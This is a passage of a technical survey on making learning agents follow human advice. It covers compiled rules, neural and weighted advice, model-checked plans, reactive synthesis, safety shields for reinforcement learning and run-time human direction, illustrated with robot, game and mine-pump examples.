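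The experiments support the claims that compiled advice can be much better than no guidance and that it can make learning faster. They provide less evidence about controllability, because Gordon and Subramanian measured how often the agent succeeded and how quickly it learned, but not whether it did what the advice recommended. The critic would give an agent the full payoff for escaping even if it never slowed the pursuer down. Whether the rules still follow the advice after learning is a further question.

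In the 1993 experiments, the same compiler and movement rules produced useful behaviour from different advice in the chase and the navigation task. But the sensors, available actions and task also changed, so the results can't show how much of the difference in behaviour came from the advice. The designers didn't test whether changing only the advice changes behaviour as intended, which they could have done by doubling the distance to keep from obstacles, recompiling the rules and measuring the result.

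## How binding advice stays once the agent chooses and learns

Suppose a designer gives a robot two pieces of advice, to avoid boxes and to keep two metres away from people. The compiled rule for boxes sometimes turns the robot towards a wall, so learning ought to change it. The rule for people does what the designer wanted, but it uses extra fuel because the robot takes detours. Suppose the robot runs out of fuel on 10 trips in 100 when it keeps its distance from people, and on 2 in 100 when it drives straight past them. A learning program that counts only arrivals will then weaken both rules.

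Both rules lower the payoff, so the two cases can't be told apart by payoff alone. SAMUEL's refinement of compiled rules has the same weakness. The designer could add a penalty for going near people, but that means giving the same advice again as a number, and too small a penalty won't change what the robot learns.

Whether advice survives therefore depends on the role the designer gives it:

| Role of the advice | What it does | What happens if ignoring it pays |
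|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Determines how the agent behaves before it learns | Learning can replace it |
| Weighted preference | Counts for an action alongside other considerations | Other considerations can outweigh it |
| Constraint | Rules out some behaviour altogether | The agent has to forgo the payoff |

SAMUEL uses compiled rules as a starting point that it can rewrite. The rules also act as weighted preferences, because their strengths affect the bidding. SAMUEL has no way to enforce a rule as a constraint.

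### Advice that learning can rewrite

Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik's system RATLE (1996) puts a person's advice into the same neural network that the agent learns with. The agent uses Q-learning, which trains the network from experience to estimate how much reward the agent can expect from each action in its current situation. The person writes the advice in a formal language, and RATLE translates it into extra units and connections, which learning can alter like the rest of the network.

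The rule "if a box is close and on the right, turn left" could be translated into a unit with a threshold of 6 and a connection of weight 4 from each of the two sensor readings. One reading alone contributes only 4, but both together contribute 8 and switch the unit on. Another connection from this unit then raises the estimate for turning left. If the network's estimates without the advice are 0.3 for left and 0.6 for right, and the new connection adds 0.5, the estimate for left rises to 0.8 and the robot turns left instead of right.

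If left turns keep ending in collisions, learning might reduce the added 0.5 to 0.2, and the robot would turn right again. Learning can also change the rule's conditions. If the weight from "close" rose from 4 to 7, that reading alone would switch the unit on, and the robot would favour turning left for a close box on either side. The unit would remain in the network but no longer represent the advice.

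Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice significantly increased the agent's reward, no matter when in training they gave it. They did not deal with overlapping or conflicting advice, as Fürnkranz and colleagues point out.

*Incorporating Advice into Neuroevolution of Adaptive Agents* (Yong, Stanley and colleagues) adapts this translation for NERO, a video game in which the player trains a team of simulated robots. A neural network chooses each robot's actions directly, without estimating rewards. An evolutionary algorithm improves the networks during play by replacing the worst robots with altered offspring of the best.

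The researchers first trained 50 robots to go to a flag, then put a wall in front of it. Robots without advice needed about a minute of game time to find a way round. The advice was to go round the right side of the wall, and the system inserted this as a translated rule into 20 of the 50 robots' networks.

The player can also set a confidence level between 0 and 1. At a level of *x*, the part of the network that contains the advice has a 1 − *x* chance of mutating each time the robot reproduces. At 1 it never mutates, and Yong and colleagues suggest that this setting can implement hard rules.

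They tested the setting by moving the flag so that the advice became wrong, and later right again:

| Side the robots had to take | Generations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0–600 | By about generation 450, performance was 11 out of 50 without advice and 13 with full confidence in it |
| Left | 601–1400 | Robots without advice took over 200 generations longer to learn than robots with it |
| Right | 1401–2100 | All groups relearned equally well |

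Performance is the number of robots that reached the flag, averaged over time. The test was demanding because each robot had only 5.5 seconds and the shortest route took 3 to 5 seconds. The averages come from only three runs, so the difference between 11 and 13 is less informative than the pattern across the three stages.

The result for the left side surprised the researchers because the advice told the robots to go the wrong way. In the successful networks, they found that evolution had kept the advice and turned it into a rule for going left. Robots with a confidence level of 0.5 made this change faster than those with full confidence.

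But the robots with full confidence also learned to go left, even though evolution could not alter the part of their networks that contained the advice. The change must have come from the rest of the network, which can use the same signal differently or overpower it. This counts against the suggestion that full confidence produces a hard rule, since a robot can end up doing the opposite of the advice it still stores.

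That was useful in the game because the flag had moved. If the player had said "go right" to avoid a road on the left, the same learning process would have sent the robots onto the road whenever it was the quicker way to the flag.

### Advice that competes with other considerations

In the Hearts experiments, Fürnkranz and colleagues kept the wording of the advice fixed and let the program learn only how much weight to give each piece. The program used some pieces to describe the situation, such as whether the queen of spades was already out or an opponent had run out of a suit. The other nine recommended cards.

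One version described the situation with nine yes-or-no facts, giving 2^9 = 512 possible situations. The program stored a weight for each of the nine recommending pieces in each situation, or 4,608 weights in all. For each card, it added up the weights of the pieces that recommended it, then played the card with the highest total. All the weights started equal, so at first the program played exactly like the player that counts each piece as one vote.

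After each trick, the program adjusted the weights of the pieces that had recommended the card it played:

new weight = *w* + α(*w′* − *w*)

Here *w* is the piece's weight in the situation where the program chose the card, *w′* is its weight in the next situation, and α sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 followed by one of 0.8 rises to 0.53. After the last trick, the game's final score, rescaled so that 1 is best and 0 is worst, replaces *w′*. Over many games, the final scores come to influence the weights used in earlier decisions.

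The learned weights eventually outperformed equal votes. When trained against random players, the player with learned weights was still worse than the equal-vote player after 1,000 games, and it reached its best level after about 10,000.

When the researchers had the program follow only the piece of advice with the highest weight, it played worse. SAMUEL also counts only the strongest rule for each action, but the best method may depend on where the rules come from. A genetic algorithm can produce many near-copies of a bad rule, whereas a person wrote the few pieces of Hearts advice for different reasons, so agreement between them was better evidence.

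One advantage of this method is that designers can still read the advice. But they can't tell from reading a piece of advice whether the program will follow it, because that depends on its weight in the current situation and on the weights of the other pieces. A piece with a weight close to zero stays in the program but has almost no effect.

A person can also set the balance by hand. In the simulation league of RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition, a program called a coach sees the whole field and can occasionally send the players advice. Carpenter, Riley and colleagues built a team, ChaMeleons-2001, whose players weigh this advice against their other options (*Integration of Advice in an Action-Selection Architecture*, 2003).

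A player with the ball goes down a list of options and takes the first one whose estimated chance of success is high enough. These are some of the entries:

| Rank | Option | Minimum chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shoot on goal | 0.8 |
| 2 | Pass that the coach recommends to set up a shot | 0.7 |
| 3 | Pass to set up a shot | 0.8 |
| 4 | Pass forward | 0.75 |
| 8 | Forward pass that the coach recommends | 0.8 |
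| 11 | Shoot on goal | 0.6 |

Suppose the coach recommends passing to a teammate who could then shoot, and the pass has a 0.72 chance of success. If the player's own shot has a 0.85 chance, the player shoots and ignores the coach. If the shot has only a 0.65 chance, the player makes the pass. Without the recommendation, the same pass would need a 0.8 chance, so the player would move down the list. The coach's advice has less influence on other forward passes, where a recommended pass ranks below an ordinary one and needs a higher chance of success.

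Carpenter and colleagues tested the team in sets of thirty games against the same opponent:

- With its own coach, the team's goal difference was about three times better than with no coach. The team also improved significantly with each of the two other coaches they tried.
- When the players followed all the coach's advice, they did slightly but significantly worse than when they could ignore it.
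- With random advice, they did far worse than with no coach.

Most of the improvement therefore came from good advice, and the freedom to ignore it added a little more. The result with random advice suggests that the thresholds are a weak defence against bad advice, if the players weighed the random advice in the usual way, which Carpenter and colleagues don't specify. A threshold tests whether a pass is likely to reach its target, so a pointless pass to an unmarked teammate easily meets it.

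The researchers chose the thresholds by hand, so a designer who knows the estimated chances can tell from the list when the coach's advice will prevail. The players in these tests did not learn new thresholds. If they had, the list would have given the designer no more assurance than the weights in Hearts.

### Plans that an agent checks again after learning

Some advice should hold even when the agent has good reasons to ignore it. Diana Gordon later worked on this problem in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), where she wanted agents to learn while keeping properties that people had specified beforehand. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. Gordon considered the law too general to implement directly. Somebody has to turn it into properties that a program can test, such as "Never delete a user's file".

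Gordon's agents use finite-state plans. A finite-state plan has a fixed number of states, such as "collecting" and "delivering", a set of actions that the agent may take in each state, and transitions that determine which state comes next. Her example is a mission to another planet. A far rover collects samples and passes them to an intermediary rover, which carries them to a lander. The lander can receive samples, transmit data to Earth or pause. The designers want the mission to have two properties:

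- The intermediary never delivers while the lander is transmitting. Gordon calls a ban of this kind an *Invariance* property and writes it □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit), where □ means "always".
- If the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives. This is a *Response* property, written □(F-deliver → ◇L-receive), where ◇ means "eventually".

*Model checking* is an automatic way to find out whether a plan has such a property. A program builds a finite model of the system and searches every state the system can reach. If the property fails, the program produces a counterexample, a sequence of actions that violates it. If the model is accurate, a completed search that finds no counterexample shows that the property holds, whereas an agent that passes 1,000 simulated episodes might still fail in the next one.

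The two rovers have two states each and the lander has three, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Gordon still expected most readers to find it difficult or impossible to tell from diagrams of the plans whether the two properties hold. Her model checker found that both do. The search becomes much larger with more agents because their state counts multiply. Ten agents with three states each have 59,049 combinations.

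The designers verify the plans before the mission and repair any faults. During the mission, an agent may make small changes to its plan, one at a time, to deal with something unexpected. The most powerful agent, such as the lander, then checks the changed plan. If a property no longer holds, the agent can return to the old plan and try a different change, or repair the new one.

Some changes need no further check. Gordon proved that deleting a transition from a plan can't break any property that the plan already had. A plan has a property only if every sequence of actions it allows has that property. Deleting a transition removes some sequences and adds none, so all the remaining ones were in the original plan and have the property too. If *S* is the original plan, *S′* the changed one, and *L* the set of sequences that a plan allows, then

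*L*(*S′*) ⊆ *L*(*S*)

For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can remove "transmit" from its allowed actions without any further check. However, Gordon acknowledges that the proof also holds when an agent deletes so much that its plan allows no sequences. Such a plan still has every property, because no sequence is left to break one. The learner therefore has to check separately that it hasn't made the plan useless.

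Adding a transition can break a property, most simply by allowing an action that the property bans. In a change that Gordon calls "stay", the agent changes its plan so that a condition that used to move it to another state now keeps it where it is. This can't break an Invariance property in a single plan, because the agent gains no new states or actions, but it can break a Response property. If action *a* used to lead to a state where action *d* eventually followed, but now leaves the agent in the same state, the agent may repeat *a* forever and never take *d*.

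When several agents have separate plans, "stay" can break a ban as well. Suppose the lander changes its plan so that it remains in its transmitting state in a case where it used to switch to receiving:

| | Far rover | Intermediary | Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at the start | Collecting | Receiving | Transmitting |
| Action | Deliver | Receive | Transmit |
| Next state, original plans | Delivering | Delivering | Receiving |
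| Next state, after the change | Delivering | Delivering | Transmitting |

In its delivering state, the intermediary can only deliver. Under the original plans, the lander is then ready to receive. After the change, the lander may transmit while the intermediary delivers, which the first property forbids. The lander gained no new actions and the intermediary's plan is unchanged, so inspecting either plan separately would not reveal the fault.

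For changes that might break something, Gordon developed checks that repeat only part of the work. The three agents have 12 possible joint actions, so a table of what happens next has 12 × 12 = 144 entries. If the lander changes what it does in one state after one joint action, only 4 entries can change, one for each combination of the two rovers' states, so the program updates only those. One version of the check also starts its search from the affected states instead of the beginning of the mission.

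The largest speed-up that Gordon measured, for one of these methods against standard verification, was about half a billion-fold, which would cut a 16-year check to about a second. Other changes and properties may benefit far less. Some of the faster checks may also reject harmless changes, though they never accept a plan that breaks a property of the kinds they cover.

The guarantees cover only what is in the model. Gordon's plans specify which actions an agent may take in each state but leave out how it chooses between them, including any use of its sensors. Her examples can therefore express "never deliver while the lander is transmitting", but not "keep two metres away from people". A designer would have to add people and distances to the model to express the second rule, and any guarantee would then depend on how accurately the model described people's movements.

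Gordon also assumed that a person or an evolutionary algorithm would produce the first plans, rather than compiling them from advice. Although rules can express the same plan more briefly, she preferred finite-state plans because rules interact in complex ways that make them very hard to verify. Her earlier compiler produced rules, so this verification method did not apply directly to its output. The two lines of work stayed separate, even though advice could in principle supply both the rules and the properties to check them against.

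### Repairing one fault without causing another

Gordon left the repair of faulty plans to future research. Later projects worked on this, including one for the Air Force Research Laboratory (2019). Its framework rechecked the critical properties that an adaptive system's self-repair might affect and estimated the risk that a repair would break them. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) instead leaves the learner as it is and adds a shield that overrides its unsafe actions.

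Like learning, repairing a controller can undo something that worked. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a method that keeps a set of committed constraints while it repairs a controller. If the controller meets all of these but breaks a further constraint, adding that constraint to the set rules out the current controller. The repair then has to find one that meets the old and new constraints together. The proof that this search ends assumes, among other things, a finite set of constraints and a limit on how far ahead the verification looks.

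Verification has also become practical for some lists of rules. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a language model writes the rules and a program repairs them with small edits, such as dropping a rule, adding a condition or swapping two neighbouring rules. An approximate calculation ranks the edits quickly. Before using any list, the system checks it with PRISM, a model checker that calculates the probability of meeting a requirement. To keep a compiled rule binding, someone with a model of the agent's surroundings could recheck it this way after every edit.

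Garrone (2026), in *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision*, uses simulation tests instead of a proof. The controller consists of a finite list of rules and logs the reasons for its decisions. Explicit tests detect particular kinds of failure, and each kind has a predefined repair that adds a rule, deletes one or changes the order of priority. Garrone then tests the repaired controller in simulations that were not used to choose the repair, to guard against an edit that works only in the runs that revealed the fault.

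The benchmark is a simplified simulation of a business that has to manage its stock with limited money. The experiments had three outcomes:

| Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Failures that came from a lack of resources | No single rule edit repaired them |
| Failures that an edit partly repaired | Garrone's procedure rejected the repairs because they missed a required threshold or broke a guardrail |
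| Orders that varied too much | One edit repaired the failure |

The rejected repairs are the most relevant to advice. Each one improved something, and a learner that measured only that improvement would have kept it. Garrone's procedure also required repairs to stay within limits, much as a designer might require the robot to reach more targets without going closer to people.

These tests provide weaker assurance than model checking. A controller that fails about 3 per cent of the time has roughly a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 new simulations, so a repaired controller that passes them all could still fail that often. However, simulation tests don't require a model small enough to search completely.

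The repair succeeded on a known fault in a single simulated business, where Garrone had caused the variation in orders by removing a rule that smoothed them out. The experiment doesn't show how often one edit would be enough when nobody knows what is wrong with the rules, or whether the procedure would work for a robot.

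## What designers can check and correct before the agent acts

The best time to find a fault in a robot's rules is before the robot moves, when fixing it takes only an edit. Designers can read the finished rule set, run it in a simulator, search it for conflicts and gaps, and calculate how long a decision can take. They can also change the advice and recompile the rules.

### Full speed beside a box

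The Informatica paper prints the advice for the navigation task. In English, it amounts to this:

1. If no obstacle is close, get close to the target.
2. If an obstacle is close, avoid it.
3. Keep the speed high.

The third piece of advice has no condition. Because the agent controls its own speed, the compiler can turn this advice directly into a rule that always sets the speed to high. It turns the second piece into rules such as "if an obstacle is close and on the right, turn left". When a box is close on the right, both rules match. Turning and speed are separate controls, so the rules don't conflict, and together they let the agent pass the box at high speed.

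This conclusion and the ones below about the word "avoid" are inferences from the printed advice that Gordon and Subramanian do not draw themselves. A designer could have made them before the first run.

Speed matters here because a faster robot needs more room to turn. A robot that travels at speed *v* and turns at ω radians a second follows a circle of radius

r = v/ω

Suppose the robot turns at 45 degrees (about 0.785 radians) a second. Its turning radius is 1.27 metres at a speed of 1 metre a second, and 0.64 metres at half that speed. If it starts to turn when a long wall is 1 metre ahead, it will hit the wall at full speed but miss it at half speed, ignoring the robot's own width. A simulator would show this collision only if the robot approached a wall at full speed in one of the runs.

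The designer can correct the third piece of advice by adding a condition, so that the robot keeps its speed high only when no obstacle is close. The designer also has to add "if an obstacle is close, keep the speed low", because otherwise no compiled rule would set the speed beside a box, and the random rule could still set it to full speed.

To check the rules, a designer also needs to know how the agent chooses between those that match. If SAMUEL scores each rule by how many of its conditions hold, the original speed rule scores zero because it has no conditions. SAMUEL could then choose the turning rule over it, although the robot could follow both. Gordon and Subramanian don't explain whether SAMUEL chooses the turn and the speed separately.

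### What "avoid" asks for

By the compiler's definition, the robot avoids a box if the box is not close *and* the robot is not moving head-on towards it. Changing "and" to "or" would give a different instruction:

| Situation | Avoiding, with "and"? | Avoiding, with "or"? |
|---|---|---|
| Box far away, robot driving past it | Yes | Yes |
| Box far away, robot driving straight at it | No | Yes |
| Box close, robot driving past it | No | Yes |
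| Box close, robot driving straight at it | No | No |

A person who says "avoid the boxes" probably means "don't hit them". A robot that passes close to a box without touching it has followed the advice in that sense, but not by the definition with "and". In a doorway so narrow that one of the posts is always close, the robot can't satisfy the advice under that definition, even if it would fit through easily.

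The definition is also too lenient in some cases. A robot just outside the "close" range, moving slightly off head-on, counts as avoiding the box even if it is about to clip a corner at full speed. The definition doesn't include speed, the robot's width or where the robot will be a second later.

The compiled rules are even further from what the adviser probably meant. The navigating agent has no heading sensor, so its rules test which side the box is on. If a box is close and directly to the right, the robot is already driving past it, but the rule still recommends a left turn. A designer who only wants the robot to avoid collisions would do better to change the definition than to correct such rules one by one.

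### Conflicts, gaps and reaction time

A program can do some of this checking by comparing every pair of rules. Two rules overlap if, for every sensor that both of them test, their ranges have a value in common. They conflict if they overlap and recommend actions that the agent can't perform together. The program would compare 861 pairs (42 × 41 / 2) for the 42 navigation rules and 36 pairs for the version with nine rules. In the chase, it would catch any conflict between rules that recommend "left" and "right" when a slow pursuer is straight ahead.

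To find gaps, the program can divide each sensor's range wherever a rule has a boundary, then check whether a rule matches each combination of pieces. Five sensors with three pieces each give 3^5 = 243 combinations. The program has to leave out the random rule, which would make every gap look covered. Neither search can detect a rule that is wrong, such as one that steers the robot towards a wall beside a box.

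Designers can also calculate the longest time a decision will take. With the timings Mitchell reported, testing 42 rules would take about 668 milliseconds and testing nine about 206. A robot moving at 1 metre a second would travel 67 centimetres before responding with 42 rules and 21 centimetres with nine. The choice of ranges that reduced the navigation rules from 42 to nine would therefore also have made the robot respond about three times as fast. A planner's delay is harder to predict because it depends on the problem the planner has to solve.

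After an edit, the designer can recompile and compare the old and new lists. Suppose the designer wants the robot to keep twice as far from boxes and changes "close" from 1 metre to 2. The advice to approach the target applies only when no obstacle is close, so the edit also shrinks the area in which the robot heads for the target. If the boxes stand 2.5 metres apart in a square grid, every point on the floor is within 1.8 metres of a box, so a box is always close and the advice to approach the target never applies. The comparison would show which ranges had changed, but the designer would probably need a map or a simulation to notice this effect.

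### Requests that no controller can satisfy

If Gordon and Subramanian's compiler can't find a way to achieve a goal, it produces no rule and gives no warning. Reactive synthesis handles this case better. It automatically builds a controller from a formal specification of what the controller must do. The controller meets the specification whatever its sensors detect, as long as the environment behaves as the designer assumed. If no such controller exists, the method reports failure.

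Designers usually write the specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and ○ means "at the next step". The formula □◇*p* means that *p* is true infinitely often.

Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, applied the method to mobile robots. Their procedure works like this:

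1. Divide the floor plan into cells, and give each cell, action and sensor a variable that is true or false.
2. Write down the assumptions about the environment, φᵉ, and the behaviour required of the robot, φˢ.
3. Build a finite-state machine that chooses the robot's next cell and actions from its sensor readings and satisfies φᵉ ⇒ φˢ.
4. Connect the machine to low-level controllers that drive the robot from cell to cell.

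The specification can include instructions such as "If you see Mika, go to room P3, otherwise stay where you are." But the implication φᵉ ⇒ φˢ is true whenever φᵉ, the set of assumptions about the environment, is false. If the environment breaks an assumption, the robot can do anything without violating the specification. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also assume perfect sensors, so their guarantee wouldn't cover a robot that mistakes two boxes for a wall.

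Designers don't have to write the formulas themselves. Raman and Kress-Gazit, in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, describe LTLMoP, a toolkit that translates a restricted form of English into LTL. One of their examples has two lines:

| Structured English | LTL |
|---|---|
| Always not porch | □¬○porch |
| Visit porch | □◇porch |

The first line bans the robot from the porch at every later step, and the second requires it to go there repeatedly. Raman and Kress-Gazit call such a request *unsatisfiable* because the robot can't fulfil it whatever happens around it.

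A request is *unrealizable* if the robot could fulfil it in some circumstances but the environment can prevent it from doing so. For example, "If you are sensing whistle then do porch", or □(whistle ⇒ ○porch), is unrealizable because the robot might hear the whistle in the bedroom, which is two moves from the porch, and it can't get there in one move.

Some of these faults are hard to see. In another example, a robot starts on the deck of a house and has to keep visiting the porch. It must not enter the kitchen when it senses a person, or the living room when it senses fire, and it never senses both at once. The deck connects only to the bedroom and the kitchen. The bedroom connects only to the deck and the living room. The environment can then keep the robot away from the porch forever:

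| Robot's location | What it senses | Room it can't enter | Where it can still go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deck | A person | Kitchen | Bedroom |
| Bedroom | Fire | Living room | Deck |
| Deck | A person | Kitchen | Bedroom |

LTLMoP presents this as a game. The user chooses the robot's moves while the program chooses the sensor readings, and after a few turns the user can see why the robot will never get to the porch. The designer could then add an assumption, for instance that the robot will repeatedly find neither a person nor fire. The robot could then wait on the deck until it finds neither, and cross the kitchen.

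The toolkit also highlights the sentences that cause a failure. To do this, it distinguishes two ways in which a robot can fail:

- **The robot runs out of legal moves.** The program collects every state in which some sensor reading would leave the robot with no legal move. It then adds states from which the environment can force the robot into one of those already collected, and repeats this until it finds no more. If the collection includes a starting state, the environment can trap the robot.
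- **The robot can keep moving but never reaches a goal.** The program adds the goals one at a time and tries to build a controller after each. The first goal that makes the attempt fail is the one to show the user.

Raman and Kress-Gazit tried this on a specification for a robot playing hide-and-seek. A reader can understand each of its thirteen short sentences separately, but three of them together cause a fault. The robot starts hiding when it finds the other player, keeps counting until it hears a whistle, and must never hide and count at once. If its sensor reports that it has found the other player while it is still counting, it has no legal next state. People would assume that the robot finds the other player only while seeking, but no sentence states this.

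The same difficulty limits how much designers can learn by reading compiled rules. A list of 42 rules has 11,480 possible groups of three, so a reader who understands each rule may still miss a group that causes trouble. In SAMUEL, chance makes the agent's behavior even harder to predict. If two equally strong rules recommend different turns at each of ten steps, the agent could make any of 1,024 sequences of turns.

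Contradictory assumptions cause a different problem. Raman and Kress-Gazit took the two lines about the porch and added an assumption that the robot both hears and does not hear the whistle. No environment can satisfy this, so φᵉ is always false and any controller satisfies φᵉ ⇒ φˢ. The synthesis algorithm returned a single-state controller that keeps the robot on the porch, counting forever, even though the first line bans it from the porch. The toolkit warns the user about such trivial controllers.

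Reactive synthesis also has to contend with the cost of preparing for every situation. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore use a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. Its formulas have this form:

(θᵉ ∧ □ρᵉ ∧ □◇Jᵉ) ⇒ (θˢ ∧ □ρˢ ∧ □◇Jˢ)

On each side, θ is a condition on the starting state, ρ restricts what can happen from one step to the next, and J is a goal to meet repeatedly. Each side can have several such goals. Synthesis takes polynomial time for GR(1), but for LTL in general the time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, growing like 2^(2^n) (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*).

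The polynomial is in the number of states, though, and that number can double with each added sensor, as in Ginsberg's count. GR(1) also can't express some requirements, such as that something must eventually become true and then stay true forever. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that this limit seldom mattered for robot tasks.

A successful synthesis shows only that the controller satisfies the formula. Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem (2009), in *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies*, warn that a specification may be incomplete or conflict with what the designer intended. If a designer asked only that the robot never be close to a box or head-on towards one, a robot that started well away from the boxes could comply by never moving. Dimitrova (2021), in *Reactive Synthesis Beyond Realizability*, also describes writing the right specification as challenging in itself.

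Explanations in ordinary language may help designers notice such mistakes. In *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Raman, Lignos and colleagues built a system that takes commands in natural language and gives non-experts feedback on those it can't carry out. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* describes a system that also explains the robot's actions while it runs.

### Compiling only what must never happen

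Designers can compile a few prohibitions and leave the rest of the behaviour to a learning agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this with a *shield*, a component that blocks actions that could violate a safety specification. The shield lets a designer enforce advice as a constraint, which SAMUEL did not.

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield before the agent acts, from the safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent responds. The *winning region*, W, contains every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. During the run, the shield applies a simple test to the agent's chosen action *a*:

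- If *a* is sure to keep the system in W, the agent performs *a*.
- Otherwise, the agent performs a different action that keeps the system in W.

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives "turn right" as an example of an action that a shield can substitute for an unsafe one. The shield can also give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses.

Computing W in advance lets the shield act before danger is visible. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and once it opens it has to stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres even if the agent tries to close it immediately. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, whereas a rule that tested only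 for a full tank would act too late to prevent an overflow.

If the navigating agent had been given a shield against collisions, its designer could have left the advice about high speed unchanged. Near a wall, the shield would have to block full speed while the robot still had room to turn, which it could do only if the model included walls and the correct turning radius. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe if the environment conforms to the model, but their guarantee doesn't cover environments that don't conform.

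The shield also has to stay in place after training because the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions. In one version of the method, the agent gets the same reward for choosing an unsafe action as for the safe action the shield substitutes, so it has no reason to change its choice. The shield checks every action regardless of what the agent has learned, whereas Gordon's agents had to recheck their plans after learning.

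The computation needed to build a shield depends on the specification and the simplified model, and irrelevant details of the environment don't add to it. This makes building a shield much more practical than compiling a complete plan. But a shield only prevents harm, so the robot still needs advice or learning to reach the target.

### When the shield's assumptions fail

Georgescu and colleagues developed a method for repairing a shield when the environment breaks one of its assumptions. Their first test, Minepump, is a simulated mine with a pump and these rules:

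- When the water is high, turn the pump on.
- When there is methane, turn the pump off, because pumping could cause an explosion.

The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the agent can't obey both rules, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

A monitor watches for broken assumptions. When it detects one, the system pauses the agent's normal operation and repairs the specification in three steps:

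1. It weakens the assumption to allow what has just happened. In Minepump, it drops the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
2. It tests whether a controller could still satisfy all the rules. In Minepump, none can.
3. It finds a way in which the environment could force a violation, and weakens the rules until a controller exists. The first rule becomes "when the water is high *and there is no methane*, turn the pump on".

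Designers still have to decide beforehand which rules matter most, because logic alone doesn't determine which rule to weaken. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the rule that the pump must run when the water is high, because they assume that pumping in methane is highly dangerous. A controller would also exist if they instead allowed the pump to run in methane whenever the water was high.

They trained the agents in a mine where the assumption held and tested them in one where it could fail. Rewards closer to zero are better:

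| Agent | Followed the repaired rules in the test | Average reward in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent, shield for both original rules | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent, repairable shield | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |

The repairable shield ensured compliance with a moderate loss of reward, and the agent did much better than the fixed controller. But the 100 per cent compliance is with the weaker rules, which no longer require the agent to pump when there is methane, so the water may stay high for as long as the methane lasts. To guarantee that the water eventually goes down, Georgescu and colleagues had to assume that the methane would repeatedly clear for two steps in a row. No monitor can detect from a finite run that this assumption is false, because the methane could still clear later.

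The other test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for air. In the original model, the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test it began to use two once its supply fell to 48. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step in the model, so it needs 20 steps to surface from a depth of 80. That takes 20 units of oxygen at the original rate and 40 at the doubled rate, so a submarine with 30 units would survive only at the original rate.

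In the repair that Georgescu and colleagues show, the system dropped the assumption about oxygen use and found that no controller could then meet all the goals. It removed two of the goals for rescuing divers but kept the rule against running out of oxygen. In the test, the submarine never ran out of oxygen with the repairable shield, but it almost always did with shields built for the original rate of oxygen use.

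The average test score was 59 with the repairable shield and 76 with a shield built for the faster rate from the start. This difference may be due to chance, because each had only five training runs and the scores varied widely. Two other learning methods, which discourage safety violations during training, also kept the submarine supplied with oxygen but scored only 20 and 22.

Each repair gives the designer a list of the assumptions and goals that the system changed, but only after the system has removed the goals. A repair never makes a rule stricter, and if every less drastic change fails, it can weaken a rule until the rule requires nothing. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repairs may be slow for large specifications. A robot can't always pause safely while it waits for a new shield.

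### Steering the agent while it acts

A person watching the agent might handle a surprise better than an automatic repair would. Karen Myers, a computer scientist at SRI International, worked on systems that people can guide. With her *advisable planners*, a person describes features a plan should have, and the planner takes them into account as it builds the plan. Her *directable agents* also accept guidance while working, for example about which decisions they must refer to a person.

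The main argument for run-time direction is that a person can respond to circumstances nobody foresaw. If the robot stops in front of a curtain that its sensors report as an obstacle, someone watching can tell it to push through. In the mine, an engineer who knew the methane reading came from a broken sensor could switch the pump on, whereas the repaired rules would keep it off.

Advice given while an agent is acting helps only if somebody is watching, understands the situation and responds in time. If a person takes three seconds to notice a box and speak, a robot moving at 1 metre a second has already travelled 3 metres. That response is too slow for avoiding nearby boxes, though it may be fast enough for choosing a different target. A person in a hurry can also give a bad instruction, with no chance for anyone to check its consequences first.

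Designers can combine the two approaches by compiling rules for urgent decisions and letting a person direct the slower ones, but they then have to decide whether the rules or the person takes priority. A shield that prevents the robot from touching any obstacle would also stop it from pushing through the curtain, even on a direct order. If the person can switch the shield off, the robot can get through, but the guarantee that it won't touch other obstacles then depends on that person's judgement.

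## Using language models to translate advice into rules

Gordon and Subramanian's compiler accepted advice only in its own notation and could use only background rules that someone had typed in. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, has neither restriction. A designer can write "never move fast near people" in plain English and get back a rule or a whole program, without first defining "near" or explaining why speed matters around people.

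However, a language model returns only the result, without a derivation from background rules that the designer could check step by step. Where the compiler produced nothing because it lacked a background rule, a model usually produces something plausible.

### From commands to programs

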